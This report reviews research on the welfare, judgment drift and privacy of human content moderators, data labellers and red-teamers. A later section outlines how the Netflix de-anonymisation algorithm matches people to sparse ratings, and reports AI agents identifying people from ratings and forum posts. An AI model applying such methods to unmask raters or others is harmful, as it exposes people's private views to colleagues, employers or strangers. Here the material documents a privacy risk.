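Unlike the Polish students, raters have to decide whether a comment is hateful, not whether the page looks nice. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people, who judged wrongdoing less harshly when they had already read about it. The effect disappeared when Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason and not emotion. A rater who applies a written definition of hate speech is doing something similar, so they may be less likely to drift than someone who goes by gut feeling.

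Two experiments of this type did test professional moderators, but they measured judgments of truth rather than harm. People tend to believe a claim more if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested 199 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines. The moderators first rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half true and half false. After some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale.

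Headlines the moderators had seen once before scored 0.10 points higher than new ones. The moderators rated 48.5 per cent of the familiar headlines as true, compared with 45.3 per cent of the new ones, and the increase was about as large for false headlines as for true ones. The effect was small after a single viewing, but a moderator may see the same rumour dozens of times.

In a second experiment with 239 other moderators, Lin and colleagues asked some to rate the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them. Familiar false headlines again gained about 0.09 points among moderators who rated interest, but the gain disappeared, and may have become a slight loss, among those who rated accuracy. A general warning seems less useful. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* finds no significant difference between experiments that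 warned people some statements might be false and experiments that didn't.

So moderators' training didn't protect them, but considering whether each item was true did. A moderator who checks a video for nudity isn't considering whether its claims are true, and might come to believe them. That could matter if the same person later labels misinformation for an AI developer. But the headlines weren't traumatic, and the experiments measured the effect of repetition, not of distress.

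### Becoming more alert

Distress may also have the opposite effect. The South African moderator who no longer trusted taxi drivers had become more sensitive to danger, and someone in that state might well read a threat into an ambiguous message.

Some evidence suggests that reading hate speech can make people stricter. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* reports an experiment with about 1,900 people in two countries. Those who first read examples of hate speech were about eight percentage points less likely (a coefficient of −0.08) to agree that people should be free to express opinions others find deeply offensive. This doesn't contradict the Polish experiment, which measured how offensive statements seemed, not what people thought the rules should be. Neither experiment measured hypervigilance, and the surveys of moderators' health didn't examine their decisions, so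 it is unknown whether frightened raters mark more harmless posts as harmful.

### Labelling on autopilot

Disturbing text may tire people sooner than other text. A crowdworker quoted in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said they could "just keep going" at other tasks, but labelling hate speech was so exhausting that they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes.

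The most detailed record of how labels change over a long job covers tweets that weren't chosen for being disturbing, so it is evidence about fatigue, not trauma. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. The researchers looked for runs of identical labels, which might show that a student had stopped thinking about each tweet. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three students.

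But even a careful annotator produces runs of the same label. About 15 per cent of the tweets in the final dataset are positive, 42 per cent negative and 43 per cent neutral. If the tweets arrive in random order, the average run is 1 / (1 − (0.15² + 0.42² + 0.43²)), or about 1.6. The students' average run therefore rose from slightly below that figure to slightly above it, and a few more neutral tweets in the later batches could account for some of the change.

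Agreement between the students fell much more. Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level random clicking would produce, dropped from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels to choose from, two students picked the same one about 94 per cent of the time at first and 68 per cent at the end. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute both trends to declining engagement, and note that the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines.

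Timing predicted agreement best. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, kappa was 0.98, but it was only 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The researchers suggest that students who worked at the same moment had similar energy and read borderline cases similarly. They may also have been sitting together and talking, although the software hid their labels from one another. If so, talking inflated the agreement on tweets labelled within a minute, and the drop is weaker evidence of fatigue.

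The students' speed did not indicate the quality of their labels. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when they still agreed, and their agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. A vendor that checked only for suspiciously fast clicking would have missed this drop in agreement.

Some inconsistency is also normal. *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability* finds that people who label the same hate speech twice agree with themselves less than researchers usually assume. So a rater who changes a label after a month of grim material might have changed it without that exposure.

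### Who works less, and who leaves

In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) worked with seven American annotators to build a "bridging benchmark", a dataset for recognising comments that help people talk across political divides. The annotators had contracts for 17 hours a week over ten weeks, and together labelled nearly 12,000 comments from news sites for qualities such as compassion and moral outrage. In feedback forms and interviews, they reported that toxic comments distressed them and reduced the time they were willing to work. One found the experience at times "disillusioning and demoralizing", although another said it had no major or lasting effect.

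Raters who work less have less influence on the data, long before they resign. Suppose 30 of 100 raters are immigrants, and 27 of them mark a joke about immigrants as hateful, as do 31 of the other 70. That is a majority of 58. Then 20 of the immigrants quit because they can't bear the work any longer, including 18 who marked the joke as hateful. Only 40 of the remaining 80 raters call it hateful, which is no longer a majority.

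Some evidence suggests that the people who leave could differ in this way. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) cites research in which people with more anti-Black prejudice were less inclined to see hate speech against Black people as a hate crime. Langenkamp's participants likewise found insults more offensive when they liked the group concerned. But the labels could move the other way if the raters who leave are mainly jaded and bored. Letting people refuse material doesn't necessarily change the pool either. In the project described in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022), hate speech annotators could skip an article for personal reasons, and none did.

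Studies of current staff can't answer this question. For example, Lin and colleagues only accepted moderators with at least three months at the company, which excluded anyone who left in the first weeks. A vendor could find out more cheaply by comparing how people who later left and people who stayed labeled the same posts early on. If the two groups already disagreed in their first week, departures alone would change the data.

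### Measuring distress and accuracy together

*Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested ways to blur images and measured accuracy, speed and emotional well-being in the same crowdworkers. It found that interactive blurring could reduce the emotional impact without making people slower or less accurate. But blurring also changes what a person can see, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of distress on judgment. *The role of decision making in the negative impact of content moderation* reports experiments with 222 and 225 people that randomly varied the kind of decision they made about images. These experiments measured anxiety, mood and unwanted memories, but not accuracy. No study has followed working raters for weeks to see whether those who become more distressed also become less accurate, and no one has run an experiment like the one on blurring with red-teamers.

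Researchers running such a study would have to question raters about their distress and have them label a set of test posts before their first day. They would then randomly assign half the raters to disturbing material and half to material that is equally difficult and repetitive but harmless, such as spam, with the same hours and pay. Every two weeks, both groups would answer the distress questions again and label new test posts of equal difficulty, since repeating the old posts could change the labels.

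Both groups need the same test posts because agreement also depends on the material. In one especially toxic batch from Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, annotators agreed less about compassion, apparently because there was hardly any to find. If the group given disturbing material did worse on identical posts, the researchers could tell from the pattern of errors whether its threshold had shifted or its members were clicking carelessly. They could then check whether distress had risen before the labels changed.

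The study would need about 1,100 raters in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.12 standard deviations. A large vendor has that many, but most university laboratories don't. The researchers would also have to pay raters to keep labelling the test posts after they quit, because otherwise the most distressed would drop out of the results.

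## Which workplace protections reduce the harm?

The first protection is a warning, before the job begins, about what the work contains. Workers can then turn down material they expect to hurt them, or prepare for it if they accept. But Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) note in *Worker Discretion Advised* that some warnings on social media may make people more anxious before they have seen anything, especially people with a history of trauma.

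### Why warnings are missing or vague

On crowdwork platforms, the task designer, who writes and posts the task, usually decides whether to warn workers. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 task designers, 16 in industry and seven at universities. Nearly all had posted labelling tasks, and nine had asked people to write prompts that would make a model misbehave. Some thought an accurate description was warning enough, and one just listed "toxicity" and "minority groups" among the task's keywords. Others wrote that there might be "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what kind. A few named the content, such as hate speech, or said the task could cause fear and depression.

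They had several reasons for saying so little. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen similar material on the internet. Others worried that a frank warning would shrink the pool of workers and delay the project. Some feared priming, which means changing people's answers by telling them in advance what to look for. For example, a person warned about discrimination before reading job advertisements may find more of it than they otherwise would.

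Content warnings can prime raters, which is a problem when a researcher wants spontaneous reactions. But priming is a weak reason not to warn raters in most safety labelling, where the instructions already tell them to look for hate speech. Failing to warn them can also damage the data. One designer had the impression that workers gave more short, vague answers when they hadn't been properly warned, though this wasn't tested in an experiment.

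Some designers wanted people whom a warning might deter. One declined to use a platform's filter for workers who had agreed to sensitive tasks, because the study needed people who were "sensitive to a particular extent". The interests of workers and developers conflict here, because the people whom the material upsets may also be the ones who notice what is wrong with it.

Rules rarely forced designers to protect workers. A designer whose company had a policy on warnings said there would be "no consequences" for leaving them out. All the university designers had exemptions from the stricter rules on research with human subjects. One company had a department that checked every task before release, but this seems to have been unusual.

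Task designers who want to warn workers may define "sensitive" differently. Qian, Suh and colleagues asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees, in separate sessions, to think up better warnings. One designer took "sensitive" to mean private information about workers. Another meant anything that might upset someone with a particular history, such as a victim of cyberbullying, and a third followed the content warnings on Netflix films. A worker who ticks a box to avoid sensitive tasks can't know which meaning applies. Filters by topic would be clearer, and one platform employee suggested giving the odds, for example a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of content. But filters can cost workers income, and some people discover their limits too late. One worker realised only after seeing a violent fight that they never wanted to do such a task again.

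Neither study measured whether warnings reduce distress. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured how red-teamers felt after being warned and screened. They asked 20 people from universities outside Seoul, whose graduates many South Koreans look down on, to get chatbots to express that prejudice. The advertisement said that the content might offend, and the researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Participants still reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group after a session lasting two to two and a half hours, although they also felt empowered. Everyone got the same precautions, so the study can't show how much the precautions helped.

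### Skipping an item, or leaving

No warning can describe every item, so workers also need to be able to stop partway through a task. One designer in the interviews told workers they could quit at any time without harm, but those who quit got no pay. Under that rule, the longer someone has worked on a task, the more they lose by stopping. At $12.50 an hour, which one of the crowdworkers reported earning, someone who quit a half-hour task after 25 minutes would give up about $5.20 to avoid the last five minutes.

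One worker described finishing a task for this sort of reason, even though part of it was "way too sensitive" and they wished they could have skipped that part. Several workers wanted partial pay for people who stop because of the content, and some designers agreed, including one who would use the unfinished data anyway. A platform employee proposed letting workers answer either one harmful question or five harmless ones for the same money. That is better than no choice, but workers who avoid the harmful question would have to work longer for the same pay, and the platform would need a large supply of harmless questions.

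Participants in design sessions proposed these ideas but didn't test them. Designers may not learn that they have a problem. One platform showed its feedback form only to workers who reached the end, so another designer adapted a survey tool to question people as they left. A record of skipped items would also help the developer by showing where judgments are missing.

### Limits and breaks

Daily limits are based on the assumption that more exposure causes more harm. The surveys of moderators offer little help in choosing a limit, because neither Spence and DeMarco nor Gauthier and colleagues assigned people to different numbers of hours.

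*Wellbeing-Centered UX* (Mihalache and Szostak, 2025) recommends automatic break reminders based on how long a moderator has worked and how severe the content was, because people absorbed in a task are bad at noticing their own state. Based on research into other jobs, it suggests that emotionally taxing work may need breaks of 20 minutes or more. It also recommends letting moderators choose how often they are reminded.

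What people do during breaks may matter. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, describe two earlier tests. In one, people who labelled videos of car accidents had fewer negative emotions if they watched scenery or baby animals in between. In the other, cute and relaxing images had no such benefit for people who moderated sexist, racist and threatening text.

Workers also have to be able to take the breaks they are offered. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) quotes a psychologist who advises technology companies. She said employers might provide yoga and a counsellor without considering how it affects people to be unable to leave their desks or to have a rigid number of cases to finish. Paying workers for their time instead of by quota would remove some of that pressure.

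### Changing what the worker sees

In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) tested blurred images on crowdworkers to find out how little of an image a person needs to see to judge it. Other researchers have since tried greyscale, cartoon effects and blurring that the worker can lift. In the tests that Park and colleagues review, blurring and greyscale made people feel better about images without making their judgments less accurate. Das and colleagues found much the same for interactive blurring.

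*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) tested five filters on 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. The study reports that the best filter, which turned photographs into drawings, reduced negative feelings by 30.38 per cent and scored 97.19 per cent for interpretability. Many of these professionals eventually have to inspect the original, so they suggested using the drawing as a first look. Moderators who can make a decision from the drawing do not need to open the original at all.

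Text is harder to blur than images because its meaning causes the harm. Park and colleagues built a tool that hides the target of a hateful comment and rewrites the offensive words. In one comment that blamed women for Korea's "downfall", the tool changed that word to "embarrassing moment". The researchers gave 80 people in South Korea the same 100 comments, half of them hateful, and asked which to delete. One group of 20 saw the originals, one saw comments with hidden targets, one saw softened wording, and one saw both changes but could click to reveal the original.

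The groups did not differ in mood or fatigue afterwards, although interviewees described the tool as a buffer. This is only weak evidence that softening fails. With 20 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The session also lasted just an hour, and only 11 of the 80 participants had any moderation experience.

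Labeling accuracy stayed between 0.75 and 0.80 in every group, so the tool seems safe for decisions to delete or keep comments. But people who saw altered comments rated them as less hateful. If a rater scored severity this way for an AI developer, the developer would train on a rating of the softened comment as if it were a rating of the original.

Mihalache and Szostak add that such tools must be optional and fast. A filter that takes two seconds to lift will annoy workers with a queue to clear, who will probably turn it off.

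### Rotation, colleagues and counsellors

Rotation moves people between disturbing and milder material. Pendse and colleagues take the idea from research on social workers, which recommends varied caseloads so that staff use all their skills and don't come to see the job as futile. A vendor may struggle to offer milder work that gives people a full break from harmful content. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) report that teams with less severe queues at the outsourcing company TaskUs still occasionally met plainly harmful content.

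The evidence for talking to colleagues is somewhat better, though it comes from a survey. Pendse and colleagues cite work by Spence and colleagues in which moderators were less distressed if they talked to colleagues or if their employer made mental health services available. Moderators who used the services were not reliably less distressed, but the services may still help, because people tend to see a counsellor when they are already unwell. Similarly, the link between talking to colleagues and lower distress may arise because people who feel well find it easier to chat.

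Many moderators avoid the counsellors they have. Some fear that the counsellor will report to the employer, and Steiger and colleagues cite news reports of companies pressing counsellors to share what moderators told them. Others don't want to describe what they saw, or worry about upsetting the counsellor. There may also be too few counsellors. One site in Austin had five for 450 moderators. Pendse and colleagues propose clearly separating the people who provide care from the company, and paying people who have done the job to support their peers.

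Support that stops when a contract ends misses many people who need it, since former moderators in Abdelkadir and colleagues' survey were more distressed than current ones. Contractors may lack health insurance even while they work. Pendse and colleagues mention a moderator who asked full-time employees at her company for money to see her psychiatrist. The paper suggests copying SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, whose members can qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days, which needn't be consecutive. A similar scheme could keep red-teamers insured between contracts, but someone too ill to take another contract would presumably lose the insurance eventually.

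### What the TaskUs study can show

Resilience programmes try to help people cope better with the material. Savio and colleagues, who all work for TaskUs, studied 311 of the company's moderators in its programme. Coaches and licensed professionals ran sessions during paid hours on subjects such as calming the nervous system, and attendance was 80 to 90 per cent. The moderators filled in questionnaires every six months between May 2022 and November 2023.

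The 18 months in the study's summary come from those dates, but the study followed its participants for less time than that. On average, they answered their first survey two months into the job and their third at 13.6 months, and only 131 of the 311 answered a third survey.

Among those 131, scores changed only slightly. Secondary traumatic stress, which the researchers call stable, rose from 20.19 to 21.16 on a scale from 10 to 50. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that change runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of about 2.7. Burnout rose by 1.16 points, and satisfaction from helping others fell by 1.55. Resilience, which the programme is meant to build, fell by 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 40.

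The study had no control group of similar moderators who did not get the programme, so the stable scores can't show whether the programme prevented harm. Untrained moderators might have become much worse, or they might have stayed the same too. The scores do make it unlikely that the average person who stayed and kept answering became severely traumatised during that year.

They also can't show much about those who stopped answering. The published averages imply that the 180 people without a third survey began with a secondary trauma score of about 21.8, some 1.6 points above the others. Chance could explain the gap, and some of the 180 had joined too late for a third survey. But one would expect such a gap if the more troubled moderators left.

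The finding on everyday stress is weaker still. TaskUs added those questions late, so nobody answered them at both the first and the third stage. The averages at the three stages were 11.95, 13.78 and 15.07, going from "low" to "moderate" stress. Different people make up each average, so the figures don't prove that stress rose, but they hardly support a claim that it stayed stable over the whole period.

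Hiring offers another possible explanation. Savio and colleagues write that TaskUs uses a psychological test in hiring all its moderators. In *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener*, de Villa, Edwards and colleagues (2026) studied that test in 336 moderators in the Philippines and found that it predicted later well-being. But they also write that applicants took it voluntarily for research and that taking part did not affect hiring, which is hard to reconcile with Savio and colleagues' account. The prediction was also modest. Applicants who tended to dwell on things had more secondary trauma at the first survey, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between people. If a company did select on such a test, it would also change who judges the content, since one item is about whether applicants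 think "more logically instead of emotionally".

Savio and colleagues did not use a control group, arguing that it would be unethical to withhold protection from people at risk. This assumes that the programme works, which a trial would have to establish. The programme was also a second version, so TaskUs could have introduced it at some sites and left others on the old version for a year without taking away anything workers already had. The researchers suggest comparing programmes in future and say they can't draw firm causal conclusions. TaskUs was less careful in its publicity, announcing that the stable scores were "proving" that such programmes work.

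### Leaving the role behind

A red-teamer who has spent the afternoon writing as a child abuser may need different protections than a moderator does. Pendse and colleagues looked for ideas in jobs that resemble parts of red-teaming, but they cite no trial of their proposals on red-teamers.

One proposal borrows "de-roling" and "debriefing" from actors. De-roling is deliberately stepping out of a part after a performance, and debriefing is discussing with others how it felt to play. A red-teamer could think of the abuser they play as a separate character, write the attacks under a different computer profile, log out of it at the end, and then talk to other testers.

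Testers could borrow therapists' habit of seeing each case as part of a larger effort. Managers could tell them which safety features came from their reports, so that the work feels less endless. This may well help, but a company might also find it cheaper to tell testers that their work has meaning than to shorten their shifts.

Conflict photographers learn in advance how stress shows in their own behaviour, emotions, beliefs and bodies. A photographer who notices that they are drinking more or missing deadlines might take that as a sign to cut back. Some also spend a few seconds on a small ritual before they open disturbing files, such as imagining that they are putting on a raincoat or that bulletproof glass covers the screen.

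In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), 11 industry practitioners wrote attacks in the voices of invented people. They were more reluctant to escalate when they wrote in the first person than in the third. The distance of a third-person character might therefore spare testers some discomfort and also produce a harder test, but the finding concerns what people were willing to write, not how they felt afterwards. Distance could also make some biases harder to find. Kim and colleagues' participants found biases by drawing on discrimination they had experienced, and they might have found fewer by describing somebody else's.

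### Handing the work to machines

Automation can remove the exposure itself. A tester can run prompts that someone else prepared, which one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees found easier to live with. Or one model can write the attacks and another can judge the replies, so people don't have to read most of them.

How much software screening protects raters depends on which items the software clears and what the vendor does with the time saved. Suppose ten raters check 4,000 items a day, 400 each, and one item in ten is severe, so each rater sees 40 severe items. Software then clears 3,200 harmless items, leaving 800 that include all 400 severe ones. If the vendor keeps all ten raters, each checks 80 items in a shorter day but still sees 40 severe ones. If it keeps only two raters, each still checks 400 items but now sees 200 severe ones, five times as many as before.

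Mihalache and Szostak write that automation is taking over the straightforward cases and leaving moderators the "gray area". Those cases need more thought, and people find it harder to control their emotions when they are thinking hard. The remaining cases are not necessarily the most gruesome, since software may recognise a beheading more easily than a veiled threat. Moderators' work would then be less shocking but more tiring. For red-teamers, however, Pendse and colleagues expect the remaining work to be more disturbing.

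People also have to get automated testing started. A practitioner quoted in *Organization Matters* (2025) said that human experts must supply the first examples in any field that has no data or templates yet. People were also still writing attacks in 2026. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists 17 projects in which people wrote the prompts, six of them from 2026. The listed projects that used crowdworkers date from 2022 and 2024, while all nine that used subject experts date from 2025 or 2026. This suggests that published research is moving towards specialists, though contractors may still do much of the routine testing inside companies.

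Kim and colleagues argue that detecting subtle prejudice in particular still requires human testers, because a biased answer can look neutral or even kind. They cite research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. An AI rater trained mostly on outsiders' ratings would probably miss some of that harm, and to correct it, a developer would need ratings from members of the stereotyped group.

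## Who can trace a judgment back to its author?

A developer that wants ratings from members of a stereotyped group has to record who belongs to the group, and that record makes the ratings easier to trace. The platform can look a rater up in its logs, or the logs can leak. Someone may also recognise an unnamed rater from the details in a published dataset or from the way the rater labels.

### What the platform records

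A platform has to know who its raters are to pay them. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), by the Vienna privacy group noyb, discusses how much else one platform records. It announces five complaints that noyb filed on 27 October 2026 against Scale AI, the company that runs Outlier, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. More than 900,000 freelancers use Outlier to write prompts, rank answers and do similar tasks for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google.

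Rijo (2026) reports in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that each complaint is on behalf of one worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Usually one country's regulator takes the lead on a company, but Scale has no main office in the EU, so the four regulators could reach different conclusions.

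The complaints concern trackers, code from other companies that reports what a visitor does on a web page. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) reports that Reuters read filings describing up to 19 of them. The most serious allegation for raters concerns Fullstory, a service that records how people use a website. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that, in the French complaint, noyb alleges Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. DiPLab, a Paris research group that supported the complaints, found that the recorded data could be turned into a video of the whole work session.

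A label shows only a rater's final decision, but a replay of the session could also show that they first chose the other answer, hesitated for a minute, and deleted half a sentence of explanation. For a red-teamer, it could include attacks they typed but decided not to submit.

The advertising trackers seem to receive much less. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) lists IP addresses, identifiers and page details as data allegedly sent to services such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. An advertiser might learn from these that someone works for Outlier, and perhaps on which task, but not how they voted. If Outlier did share such data, it would not be unusual. Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace-monitoring platforms, and all shared details such as workers' names and email addresses with outside companies.

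Outlier's workers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a company that verifies identities. noyb complains that these checks are invasive and that Outlier repeats them without explanation. Under its privacy policy, Scale may keep the verification data for up to two years after a worker's last contact with the company. The checks tie each account to a legal name and a face, so the platform can identify workers even if they use screen names.

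Scale replied on 28 October that the allegations were "unfounded and inaccurate", and that it discloses its practices and requires workers' consent. It said it uses the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. By early November, no regulator had ruled on the complaints. Technical evidence alone won't settle them, because network traffic records can show that data left a worker's browser but not what the worker had agreed to.

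Scale's own documents also complicate its point about consent. On some projects, workers have to switch on a separate tool that captures their screen about once a minute, including any visible private messages. Popular AI found that Scale's notice about this tool, dated August 2026, gives "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the legal basis. This ground lets a company use personal data without consent unless the person's rights outweigh the company's needs. Workers may refuse the tool, but then they can't do paid sessions on those projects.

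### What European law allows

The GDPR covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or with the help of other records. It therefore still covers a label filed under a worker number if the vendor keeps a list that matches numbers to names. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam paper, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are information about both the candidate and the examiner. A rater's verdict on a chatbot's answer likewise seems to be information about the rater.

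The same vote could be personal data for the vendor but not for a developer that receives only numbers. In 2025 the court considered coded comments that the EU's authority for failing banks had passed to a consultancy, and held that such comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of finding out who wrote them.

People also have a right to receive a copy of their data, normally within a month. Four Outlier workers asked for theirs between December 2025 and May 2026 and got no answer, according to the complaints. This should be the easiest allegation to check, since the regulators only need to see the correspondence.

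The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further for people who work through platforms, including freelancers. It bans platforms from using automated systems to infer a worker's political opinions, religion, ethnic origin or health, or to process data about their emotional state or private conversations. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used people's choices between chatbot answers to place them on a scale from secular to traditional. A platform that did this to its own raters and used the result to decide who gets tasks would probably break the directive.

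The directive also bans platforms from identifying a worker by searching a database of many people's faces. Platforms may still compare a worker's face with an earlier photo of the same worker, so a check like Persona's could be lawful if that is all it does. But searching all workers' faces for duplicates, which would catch one person with five accounts, appears to be illegal.

These rules apply to the platform, not to the developer that buys the labels. An outsourcing firm whose human managers hand out the work may not count as a platform.

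EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Five weeks before that deadline, noyb filed its complaints under the GDPR. In any country that missed the deadline, a worker generally can't sue a private platform under the directive itself, though the GDPR still applies.

### When names leak

Facebook's moderators used to log in to their work with their personal profiles. The Guardian reported in June 2017 that a software fault in late 2016 had made those profiles appear in the activity logs of groups whose administrators the moderators had removed. The remaining administrators could then see which moderator was responsible.

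The fault affected more than 1,000 moderators, about 40 of whom worked on counter-terrorism in Dublin. Facebook treated six of them as high-priority cases because suspected terrorists had probably viewed their profiles. One, an Iraqi-born Irishman in his early twenties, left the country and hid for five months. Facebook said people had probably viewed only a small fraction of the names and that it had no evidence of a threat to anyone. Separate work accounts under invented names would have prevented most of the danger.

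Raters have less to fear from the people they judge, because nobody loses an account over one vote on a chatbot's answer. But vendors have also been careless with raters' names. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had kept clients' project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some listed workers' private email addresses, and one spreadsheet sorted workers into "high quality" and suspected cheats. The files did not expose the workers' own judgments of content, but if a leaked list also gave worker numbers, a stranger could use it to put names to a whole dataset.

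Hackers are another danger. Mercor confirmed in spring 2026 that it had suffered a breach linked to LiteLLM, an open-source program that many AI companies use.

### Finding one rater in a dataset without names

Researchers often publish labels with a number in place of each rater's name. *You Are What You Annotate*, a 2023 paper, combines eight public datasets that show which annotator gave which label. It describes one of them, HS-Brexit, as also recording whether each annotator is a Muslim immigrant. Only six people labelled HS-Brexit, three of them Muslim immigrants, so anyone who knows that a particular Muslim immigrant took part can narrow that person's labels down to three possible sets.

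Larger datasets can be nearly as revealing. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed how someone who knew a little about a subscriber could find that person's record.

Their program scores every record by comparing it with the few ratings and dates that the attacker knows. A match on an obscure film counts for more than a match on a hit, because the program weights each film by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it. The program accepts the highest-scoring record only if its score exceeds the second-highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Otherwise it reports no match.

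Narayanan and Shmatikov found that eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks were enough to uniquely identify 99 per cent of the Netflix records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68 per cent. They also identified known users' records by comparing the data with public reviews on IMDb, a film website. These records revealed the users' apparent political preferences.

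The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose a dataset lists the age group, country and occupation of 4,000 raters. Of these, 800 live in Italy, 80 of those are aged 55 to 64, and four of those 80 are nurses. A colleague of one of the nurses remembers her saying that she marked a joke about priests as harmless, as 5 per cent of raters did, and a joke about hospital food as harmful, as 10 per cent did.

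If everyone labelled both jokes and the choices are independent, 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, of raters made both choices. That is about 20 people, so her labels alone don't identify her. Her age, country and occupation don't either, because they fit four people. Combining her labels with these details identifies her if none of the other three nurses made the same two choices, and the chance of that is 0.995³, or about 98.5 per cent. If she had made two popular choices, shared by 80 and 70 per cent of raters, the chance would be only 0.44³, or about 8.5 per cent.

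The real chance of a unique match may be lower, since Italian nurses of the same age may well have similar opinions. But a colleague who finds her record can read every other label she gave, including those on religion and politics.

This attack needs outside knowledge, which Netflix subscribers supplied themselves when they reviewed films on IMDb. Raters rarely publish their labels, and many have signed contracts that forbid it, so a colleague, supervisor or ex-partner is more likely to succeed than a stranger.

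*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues for publishing individual labels in medicine. It considers the risk to annotators small enough to accept because they are usually professionals who have consented, and because identifying them would take substantial knowledge and effort if their identifiers are random. That is reasonable for a radiologist labeling scans, but a vote on a joke about priests is more personal, and AI has greatly reduced the effort needed to identify who cast it.

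### What AI adds

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents that had only general instructions. The agents had to find each subscriber in a pool of 1,000 from a few ratings that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right person 79.2 per cent of the time and Claude 4.5 did so 53.3 per cent of the time. Both models date from 2025. The older method succeeded 56.0 or 60.2 per cent of the time, depending on how large an error in the dates it allowed. The main change is that the attacker no longer has to design a matching program.

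Written explanations are easier to trace to their author than ratings. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of 338 people's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and direct links removed. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent, at a cost of $1 to $4 each. When it named someone, it was right 90 per cent of the time. But all 338 had linked their forum profile to LinkedIn, so they had probably been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous.

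A more realistic test comes from interviews with 125 scientists about using AI in their research, which Anthropic published in December 2025 with some details removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) found 24 interviews that mentioned a published work and matched six of them to the publication. Some of these publications were dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

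Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This fairly answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it leaves the participants to guess which details could identify them, and a scientist may not realise that a description of an experiment can do so.

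Most raters write much less about themselves. A rater who explained a choice in Meta's Community Alignment dataset might have written only that one answer was kinder. Specialists hired to test a model on their own subject are easier to identify, because few people may know enough to have written a given prompt.

### Recognising a rater's habits

Even a rater who mentions nothing personal may be recognisable from how they work. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four people who each judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and explained why. The researchers trained a program to identify which of the four had written a given label and explanation, and tested it on sentences it hadn't seen.

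The program identified the annotator correctly 57.3 per cent of the time from a single judgment, and 96.4 per cent of the time when it averaged 50 judgments by the same person. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Averaging helps because differences in the sentences' subjects largely cancel out, while the person's habits remain. For example, one annotator wrote the longest explanations, and another chose "neither" most often.

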